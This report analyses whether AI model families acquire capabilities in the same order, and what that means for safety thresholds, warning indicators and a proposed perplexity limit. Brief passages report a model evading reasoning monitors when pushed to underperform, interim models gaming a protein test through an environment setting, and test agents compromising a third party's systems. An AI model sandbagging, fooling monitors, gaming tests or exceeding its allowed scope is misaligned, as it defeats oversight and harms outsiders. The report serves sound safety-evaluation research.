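DeepSeek's model beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scores clearly lower on security puzzles, program rewriting and abstract puzzles, so no single score can reproduce both results. Yet ranking the benchmarks by each model's scores gives almost the same order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on these rounded scores. The order clearly differs only among the mathematics competitions, which are nearly equal in difficulty. One of these has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and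 92% is only one or two problems.

The two models' profiles differ by much less than the benchmarks differ in difficulty, as in the worked example. The correlation calls for some caution because it is based on only nine benchmarks, and the wide range of scores, from 32% to 97%, raises it.

CAISI rates GPT-5.4 mini, shown in the last column, only slightly below DeepSeek's model overall. Although different companies made these two models, their scores on the five shared benchmarks outside mathematics are within three points of each other. The uneven gaps between DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6 may therefore be due partly to their different overall levels, not just to their different developers.

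### Uneven skills within cybersecurity

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was strong on general tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's overall index. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

The same model, Kimi K3, was far behind at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two institutes, used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models were able to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.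 In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

This is a large departure from what general scores would predict. In an earlier case, CAISI found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was weaker on agentic security and software tasks than even older US models such as GPT-5. But Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 in both joint tests, as expected from its higher general level. The general comparison may also overstate Kimi K3's level, because Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks.

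Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview departs in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. On this combined measure, the version Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead.

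It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also ahead at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also funding the search with up to $100 million in free use of its models, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that could settle this, because models already scored near the maximum on the existing ones.

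Others dispute even the lead in exploits. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May, estimated that the model was less than a month ahead of trend in cybersecurity and tied with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes such findings to some tests using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others being too easy to separate the two models. CAISI's results on one of the harder exploit benchmarks that appeared later agree with Epoch AI. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome flaws to GPT-5.5's 41%, while GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on security puzzles, 71% to 66%.

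A lead in one skill counts as a departure from the common order only if the model's general lead is smaller. According to the May analysis, Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead of trend in general capability. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate, that would mean it acquired exploit skills about five months early relative to its other skills. In Anthropic's chart, the model's general lead was five to seven months, which would mean it was simply more capable overall. That chart compared it only with Anthropic's earlier models, so the smaller figure better shows how it differs from other families. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two leads overlap.

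These uneven profiles also have not reversed the order of the two security tests. CAISI gave both the puzzles and the Chrome flaws to four models from three companies, and all four scored higher on the puzzles. Within exploit development, a reversal is unlikely because the stages build on one another. An exploit that can run any code usually starts by crashing the browser in a controlled way, then gains the ability to read and change the browser's memory. Model families can therefore be at very different stages even if they went through them in the same order.

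### One underlying ability or many trained at once

The general factor in benchmark scores has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can't improve those tasks separately; they can only raise the underlying ability, which improves them all. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. The scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on them all at once.

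AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained on largely unsorted web text, outperformed specialized systems at one language task after another.

Past benchmark scores would look much the same whether models have one general ability or many separate ones. If there is one, the order in which capabilities emerge depends on how much of that ability each task requires, and a new family should follow the same order. If there are many, the order partly reflects priorities that companies happened to share, and a company with different priorities could produce a different order.

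Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is some evidence that skills can improve separately. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak and gives more weight to developers' spending on specialized training data, which would be wasteful if every skill improved together. That spending is not decisive either, because companies could be finding that the data they buy for one skill improves others too.

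Kimi K3 may be a clearer case. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on the answers of Claude models, and a White House adviser has accused the company of copying Claude in this way. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so those answers would contain plenty of programming but little about exploits. If this explanation is right, the gap in the training data left Kimi K3 weak at exploits, and its general skill did not make up for it. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this because the company has not published the data.

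GLM-5.3 suggests more overlap between skills, at least between programming and security. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai stated that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai aimed to improve programming, and that the resulting model was also very good at discovering exploits. However, Z.ai chose the added data and training environments deliberately, so some of the security gain may have come from direct practice on security tasks rather than from an ability common to both skills.

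Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for. If the results followed the general factor, that would be evidence for one underlying ability. But outsiders can't see what the models trained on, so it is hard for them to know which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known "unusual" tests would be biased towards weak results.

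A training experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers could post-train copies of one base model, each on a single field, and test every copy in all the fields. Training on software would raise mathematics scores nearly as much as software scores under the deep reading, and would leave them almost unchanged under the contingent reading. The result may well depend on which two fields are compared, since programming and security may be closely linked while programming and vision are hardly linked at all. In that case, families with different priorities would mostly keep the order of closely linked skills but could reverse the order of the others.

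## What safety thresholds assume about the order of capabilities

AI safety policies set thresholds at which a developer must test a model more thoroughly, protect it better or withhold it. If model families built with different priorities can acquire skills in different orders, a threshold that gave good warning in one family may come too late in another. Depending on what it measures, a threshold may not rely on a common order at all, or it may fail when just two capabilities appear in reverse order.

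### Thresholds on training compute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add models that used less compute.

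This rule works even if every family acquires capabilities in a different order, as long as no family acquires a dangerous capability with less than 10²⁵ operations. That is a strong condition, because families need very different amounts of compute for the same skill, as PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA did.

The compute a skill requires also falls as methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 18 months. A compute threshold, like a limit on loss, is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test than for determining which are dangerous.

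### Capability levels in separate domains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies from developers and reports that they mostly set thresholds on what a model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open new routes. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still in development.

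OpenAI's High and Critical levels do not require models to reach them in any particular order across domains, because OpenAI tests each domain separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places one model at Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. If another family reached Critical in biology first, the same tests could show that.

A model could reach the Critical level in a domain before it reaches High. In biology, High means helping novices create known threats, and OpenAI tests for it with questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Critical means helping experts design new threats, or completing the whole process without human help, and the tests involve predicting how proteins and viruses behave. A model family trained heavily on protein data might become good at design before it could troubleshoot a failed experiment. OpenAI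 would probably notice this because it runs both sets of tests on the same model, but a developer that ran the Critical tests only after a model had reached High would miss it.

Anthropic's current policy assumes in one place that capabilities arrive in a certain order. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. One reason it gives is that AI research probably suits current models best, so other fields should come later. This is plausible for Claude, which is unusually good at software, but less certain for a model family whose developer concentrates on biology or materials. Anthropic's other reason, which does not depend on this order, is that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that the remaining threats would soon follow.

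Earlier versions of the policy relied more heavily on the order in which capabilities emerge. They grouped capabilities into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Numbered levels for whole models make sense only if the capabilities at each level arrive at about the same time.

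### Warning indicators

A warning indicator is an easier or safer test that a model is expected to pass before it acquires a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2024) built its first framework around such tests. It named Critical Capability Levels and promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached one. In the second version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind added an "alert threshold", a score on these tests at which a model may be near a critical level.

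In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. The commentary describes the new tier as an improvement but notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement.

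Other developers use indicators less formally. OpenAI tests whether models can find bugs in its own research experiments and describes debugging as a possible "early bellwether" of research ability. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research. That threshold is hard to test directly. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had met the research threshold it then used, and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

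A warning indicator, unlike a domain level, is useful only if two particular capabilities emerge in the same order in every model family the policy covers.

### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets developers skip some requirements, including testing by independent outside evaluators, for models that resemble a safe reference model. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer knows of no other difference that would raise the risk.

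The benchmark condition assumes that a model with lower scores is worse at the dangerous task. Across families, this holds only if benchmark scores and the dangerous capability rise together. But the Code also requires the developer to know the reference model well, so most comparisons will probably be between two models from the same developer.

Two models from one developer can differ in the relevant skill, as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 did in security after different post-training. General knowledge benchmarks might have missed that difference, but security benchmarks would probably have caught it. The inference is also safer when the reference model fell far short of the dangerous level, because if two models have equal benchmark scores, either could be better at a task nobody has tested.

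| Threshold | What must hold across families |
|---|---|
| Training compute | No family acquires the dangerous capability below the set amount |
| Capability level in one domain | No order between domains; the lower level comes first only if developers use it as notice of the higher |
| Warning indicator | The indicator comes before the dangerous capability |
| Comparison with a safe model | No model with equal or lower benchmark scores has the dangerous capability |

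### Does the indicator come first?

Using one capability as a warning indicator for a dangerous one assumes that models in every family acquire the indicator first, that the gap leaves enough time to act, and that the test detects the indicator when a model has it. If all of this is true, a developer can skip the test for the dangerous capability on any model that fails the easier indicator test.

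The order is most reliable when the dangerous capability depends on the indicator, as it does in developing a browser exploit. ExploitBench, a test built on known Chrome flaws, divides this work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. However, a model that completes the last step gets credit for all 16, whether or not it demonstrated the others. Because the scoring builds in the expected order, the final score can't show exceptions to it.

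Models can also bypass the steps. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it, and Astra failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different known flaw and used that to run arbitrary code. Someone who tested only whether Astra could exploit the first flaw would have underestimated what it could do to the browser.

Research ability gives a less strict example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls reproducing existing research a prerequisite for original research. On CORE-Bench, where a model must replicate a paper's results using the paper's code and data, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Claude still trails people at choosing which problems to work on, so these abilities have so far appeared in the expected order. But the order isn't guaranteed, because a model could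 have a good idea for an experiment and still fail to get someone else's code to run.

OpenAI's debugging test is even less closely connected to the capability it is meant to predict. The company chose debugging because it requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure, so models should improve at it early. This forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that self-improvement depends on debugging. Astra fixed 78% of the 41 bugs, below the score OpenAI uses to indicate High capability in self-improvement.

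Developers can avoid relying on the order in which capabilities emerge by testing for the dangerous capability itself. OpenAI's experts did this when they asked Astra to attack a browser and an operating system with no human guidance. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours and the official release after another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took up to 12 hours. Such tests need specialists to supervise them, and they can cause the harm they are meant to measure. Agents taking another security test, ExploitGym, compromised a third party's systems in what OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls the Hugging Face incident.

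Direct tests also give no advance warning, since a model that passes already has the capability. In biology, nobody can run the real test, so OpenAI instead asks models to predict, for example, how small changes affect a human protein. Because this is more constrained than designing something new, OpenAI believes that a poor result may indicate limited ability at design. The argument for a warning indicator uses the same reasoning, here applied within a single domain. OpenAI set the passing scores for these tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls the scores preliminary.

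### Does it come first in every family?

Developers usually choose an indicator by studying their own models. The evidence from pretraining, benchmark scores and lags suggests that the order of skills differs between families mostly when the skills emerge close together. So an indicator that appears long before the dangerous capability in one family will probably appear first in most others. But none of this evidence concerns a dangerous capability and its proposed indicator.

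A developer can improve one skill without moving a model's general capability score much, so the score can be an unreliable indicator, though it is convenient because it exists for so many models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model, Model 2, that was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

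Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give it many general skills. If so, the index would have risen only slightly while the model's research skill, which the policy is meant to track, improved a lot. A specialized model could therefore fail to trigger an alarm tied to the general score.

Developers could instead calibrate the indicator separately for each family, by measuring how far apart the two capabilities emerge in their own models and setting the alert accordingly. This removes the need for a shared order, but it requires models both below and above the dangerous level. The policy is supposed to prepare for the models above that level before they exist. Until then, developers can calibrate only on harmless pairs of skills and hope that the gap is similar for the dangerous pair. They would also have to recalibrate whenever they changed the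 training recipe.

Regulators could pool results from several families, but they would need many. Suppose they measured the gap in four families, as many as Liu and colleagues studied, and found a standard deviation of 8 index points. If the gaps were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 4.5 to 30. An indicator with an average gap of 10 points would come too late in about 1% of families if the true standard deviation were 4.5, and in 37% if it were 30.

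### How much notice the gap gives

The following example is invented. In a typical family, the indicator emerges 10 points before the dangerous capability on a general index, and models improve by 15 points a year. The average warning time is then 10/15 of a year, or eight months. If the gap varies between families with a standard deviation of 8 points, about one family in ten acquires the dangerous capability before the indicator.

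More families keep the right order but leave too little time to prepare safeguards. If preparation takes three months, the gap must be at least 3.75 points, and 22% of families have a smaller gap.

| Average gap | Average notice | Standard deviation between families | Dangerous capability first | Less than three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 months | 4 points | 0.6% | 6% |
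| 10 points | 8 months | 8 points | 11% | 22% |
| 10 points | 8 months | 12 points | 20% | 30% |
| 20 points | 16 months | 8 points | 0.6% | 2% |
| 20 points | 16 months | 12 points | 5% | 9% |

The amount of notice an indicator gives also depends on the speed of progress. Epoch AI's estimate that eight points equal about four months implies 24 points a year, which would cut the average notice in the example from eight months to five. The share of families with the wrong order would stay the same. Anthropic reports a similar acceleration in the length of software tasks that models can complete, which now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. An indicator based on two-hour tasks would once have given 21 months' notice of 16-hour tasks, and would now give 12.

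OpenAI's cybersecurity designations provide a real interval to compare with the example. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it confirmed the designation on September 1. The company therefore had to act on the higher level about six months after the lower one.

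Six months was not enough to finish the preparations, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, so the delays don't show how long safeguards for a Critical model take by themselves. The delays are still evidence that a developer can gain time by slowing down, which makes a short gap less dangerous if the developer is willing to accept the delay.

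Policies can also add a safety margin by setting the alert earlier. In the example with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average gap would have to be about 19 points, or 15 months, to reduce the share of reversed families to 1%. A typical developer would then maintain safeguards for more than a year before needing them. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, and warns that extra checks can interrupt legitimate work.

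Early frameworks set margins in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional operations. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the 2024 framework, reports a margin of at least six times. Anthropic's first policy used the same figure. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, or about five if progress is twice as fast.

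A sixfold margin is also only slightly larger than some differences between families. For example, GPT-3 and LaMDA differed roughly fivefold in the compute at which they began to do arithmetic. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support a precise figure. It had never designed its tests for one domain to establish the margin.

### Does the test detect the capability?

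Even a well-chosen indicator fails if the test misses a capability the model has, and refusals are a common cause. Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's questions about hands-on biological knowledge when refusals counted as wrong answers, below the expert score of 80% that the company uses as a threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%. Neither score measures the model's true ability, because it may have known the answers to only some of the questions it refused.

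Developers can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A more recent concern is that models may underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do this, the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI presents this mainly as a result of adversarial tests, in which it instructs the model to evade monitoring, rather than as something Astra does unprompted.

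Some tests instead overstate a model's capabilities. Interim versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers each question in a protein test had from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflects knowledge of flaws described in its training data. An indicator that a model passes too easily triggers safeguards early, which has drawbacks but is safer than missing the capability.

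Tests also go out of date. OpenAI has retired the two security tests it used to assess High capability because models now score near the maximum, and it is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for the same reason. Once every leading model passes a test, developers can't use it to anticipate further capabilities, and its replacement has no track record in other model families.

Post-training makes timing harder because a model can pass the indicator and acquire the dangerous capability between two tests. The usual response is to test again after each substantial round of post-training. But in 2024 Anthropic extended its limit between tests from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. With tests every six months, a capability goes unnoticed for three months on average.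 In the invented example, that reduces the average notice from eight months to five.

Repeated testing also can't cover everything that happens after release. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further without rerunning the tests. The developer can partly allow for this by fine-tuning the model on the indicator task before testing it, since extra training can reveal a capability earlier than prompting does. But this adds work to every test, and outsiders may still choose training data the developer didn't anticipate.

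### Has a dangerous capability arrived before its indicator?

No developer appears to have published a case in which a model passed a test for a dangerous capability but failed a test the developer had named as its precursor. The closest case is in Astra's biology results. In both tests below, the model must explain how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. One test uses well-known published protocols, and the other uses protocols that scientists wrote from their own practice and that are not online.

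| | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a strong expert (80th percentile) | 54% | 36% |
| Astra's score | 41% | 48% |
| Astra's score with refusals counted as successes | 45% | 63% |
| Above OpenAI's threshold | No | Yes |

Experts did better on the published protocols, but Astra did better on the unpublished ones. People find the published protocols easier, so anyone who had used them as an easy first test would have expected Astra to fail both. This supports the narrow conclusion that the order of difficulty for experts is a poor guide to the order for models, as it was for science questions and abstract puzzles.

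OpenAI treats the two tests as evidence for the same level and has not called either a precursor of the other, so this result is not a failed warning indicator. The failure is also uncertain, because with 108 questions the 95% interval around Astra's higher score of 45% reaches about 55%, just above the threshold, and the threshold itself comes from only 19 scientists. Astra also passed the other two biology tests, so OpenAI applied High safeguards anyway. Using several tests in one domain gave some protection against an unexpected result on one of them.

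The lack of a published reversal is weak evidence that indicators work. Developers rarely name a precursor in advance, they stop running old tests once models saturate them, and the ExploitBench scoring rule would hide a reversal. There have also been few opportunities to observe one, since Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical in any domain. Even if five independent families had each acquired a dangerous capability and all had passed the indicator first, the true rate of reversal could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Developers could improve the evidence with little effort by continuing to run retired indicators on new models and publishing the results, including those from models they never release.

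## The 2026 proposal for a shared limit based on perplexity

Tests of particular skills stop being useful once every leading model passes them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers also agree on limits to how well their models may predict text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to slow down together, but *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that nobody had yet settled how to measure the pace.

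Pachocki's measure is a base model's log-perplexity, or loss, on text outside its training data. If loss alone determined what a model can do, any two models with the same loss would have the same capabilities, and as its loss fell, every family would acquire them in the same order. The debate over the proposal is therefore also about whether a common order exists.

### Pachocki's argument

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Raising a token's predicted probability from 25% to 50%, for example, reduces its storage from two bits to one. Pachocki argues that the many techniques for building AI systems mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training better compressors. On this view, better prediction is the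 main source of new and surprising capabilities.

His evidence is the losses OpenAI published for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on unseen code from its internal codebase. The table gives the losses and the abilities Pachocki matched to them, as Cornelißen reports them. The third column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
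|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Large gains in security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences add up over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a 100-token passage a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

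Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of around 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them.

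He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

The first limit might have to come soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

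According to Cornelißen, Pachocki concedes that each developer measures loss on its own data, that a loss figure does not show what a model can do, and that reasoning at length makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. The next token is also partly unpredictable even in principle, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows how low that floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. A limit set in equal steps of loss could therefore allow much larger steps in capability near the floor.

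### How much the matched abilities prove

Models have gained abilities since 2022 while their loss has fallen, so the two were bound to correlate roughly. Training budgets would also correlate with these abilities. Periods when loss fell unusually quickly or slowly are more informative.

The first such period counts against Pachocki's argument. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later.

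The period since February 2026 supports Pachocki's view better, because loss began to fall about seven times faster and abilities in mathematics and security rose sharply. But post-training also improved during those months, so lower loss can't explain all of those gains.

The matches were also made after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has given a range of loss for the next set of capabilities but has not named any of them, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm his forecast. OpenAI could test the forecast more strictly by publishing, before it trains a model to a loss of 0.70, a list of which tasks the model should be able to do and which it should still fail.

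### Earlier evidence on loss and capabilities

Du and colleagues had already used this idea in 2024 to define an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. Besides the three large models whose checkpoints fell along shared curves, they trained 28 smaller ones from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss again had about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more training text.

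To see whether the pattern held beyond their own training recipe, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off Meta's published charts for four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta had trained these models without Chinese text and with a slightly different design. On six tests, most of the LLaMA results also followed one curve for all four sizes, but the largest model did worse than expected early in training. The public Pythia models gave similar results.

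These comparisons show that loss predicts scores within each family. A shared limit would require a LLaMA model and one of Du and colleagues' own models to reach a given score at the same loss, and the comparisons do not show this.

Their paper also contains a reason to doubt the proposal. The probability that a model gives the correct answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer. Its pretraining loss is an average over all its training text. The two losses probably fall together within a family because its models all learn from the same mixture of text. A developer that changes the mixture can lower ℓ for some answers and raise it for others while the average stays the same.

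Later work found exceptions even among nearly identical models. Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 copies of one Qwen2.5 model. The copies had similar losses, but their MMLU scores split into separate groups. Cornelißen also mentions January 2026 research from Google DeepMind showing that the model with lower perplexity is not always better.

For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each, and each model picks the option it gives the higher probability. The first gives the correct option 60% every time, so it gets every question right with an average loss of 0.51. The second gives the correct option 99% on 80 questions and 40% on the other 20. It gets 20 questions wrong, but its average loss is lower, at 0.19. This is because loss depends on how much probability the correct option gets, while the test score depends only on whether the model picks it.

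### What post-training adds at the same loss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

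The best available estimate of how much loss misses comes from open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted a formula of the form

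index = a − b × loss + c × release date,

where the index is the Epoch Capabilities Index of the finished model. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models have the same loss, the finished model that came out a year later would therefore score about seven points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain if loss stopped falling. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%.

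Seven points is a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, when the index was launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete. If that still holds, the later model could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as the earlier one, despite being no better at prediction.

The estimate covers every improvement over time other than in loss, including post-training, longer reasoning and perhaps closer tuning to the benchmarks in the index, which would exaggerate the gain. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. It also comes from years in which developers were free to improve pretraining, and a limit would change what they spend their money on.

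Ivanov also gives the best evidence for loss as a common measure. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the index across models from different developers. After the correction for tokenizers, a given loss evidently means something similar in different families. However, the formula predicts a general score, not which tasks a model can do.

The mathematical results that Pachocki ties to a loss of 0.76 depended on extended reasoning as well as prediction. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presents results from an internal model in October 2026, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. A model that predicted text equally well but answered at once would probably have solved few of those problems. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that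 a base model's loss is closely related to what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Pachocki's argument is compatible with much of this objection. According to his table, step-by-step reasoning first became useful with GPT-4, so developers could not have built reasoning models before loss had fallen that far. Loss might determine which capabilities post-training can bring out, even if it does not determine when a developer brings them out. OpenAI could test this by applying its 2026 post-training to the base model of GPT-4. If the resulting model could solve open mathematical problems, the fall in loss since GPT-4 was not necessary. If it could not, the lower loss was probably necessary, although other differences between the base models could also matter.

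This weaker version of the claim does not imply that model families acquire capabilities in the same order. Suppose a loss of 0.90 is low enough for a model to acquire both advanced programming and advanced biology. One developer then trains its model on programming, and another trains its model on biology. The two models acquire the capabilities in opposite orders, even though neither the loss nor the limit on it changes.

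### How a limit would change what developers do

Loss was a useful measure of OpenAI's progress partly because nobody outside the company was trying to control it. Once a limit applied, a developer near it would have two obvious options. It could make the same base model appear worse at prediction, or it could leave the base model alone and improve it afterwards.

The first option is easy. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious fault would also work. If a model with a loss of 0.76 had a loss of 10 on 1% of tokens, chosen so that the errors hardly affected its usefulness, its reported loss would rise to 0.85, which would hide more than half of the improvement since GPT-4.

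Replying to this objection under the 2026 post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim says that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known dataset. That seems right for accidental distortion, since a developer that wants a good model will try to lower its loss. But a limit based on perplexity would give developers a reason to sabotage the measure. Inspectors could look for sabotage by measuring loss on text the developer has never seen and by checking whether a few tokens account for most of the error.

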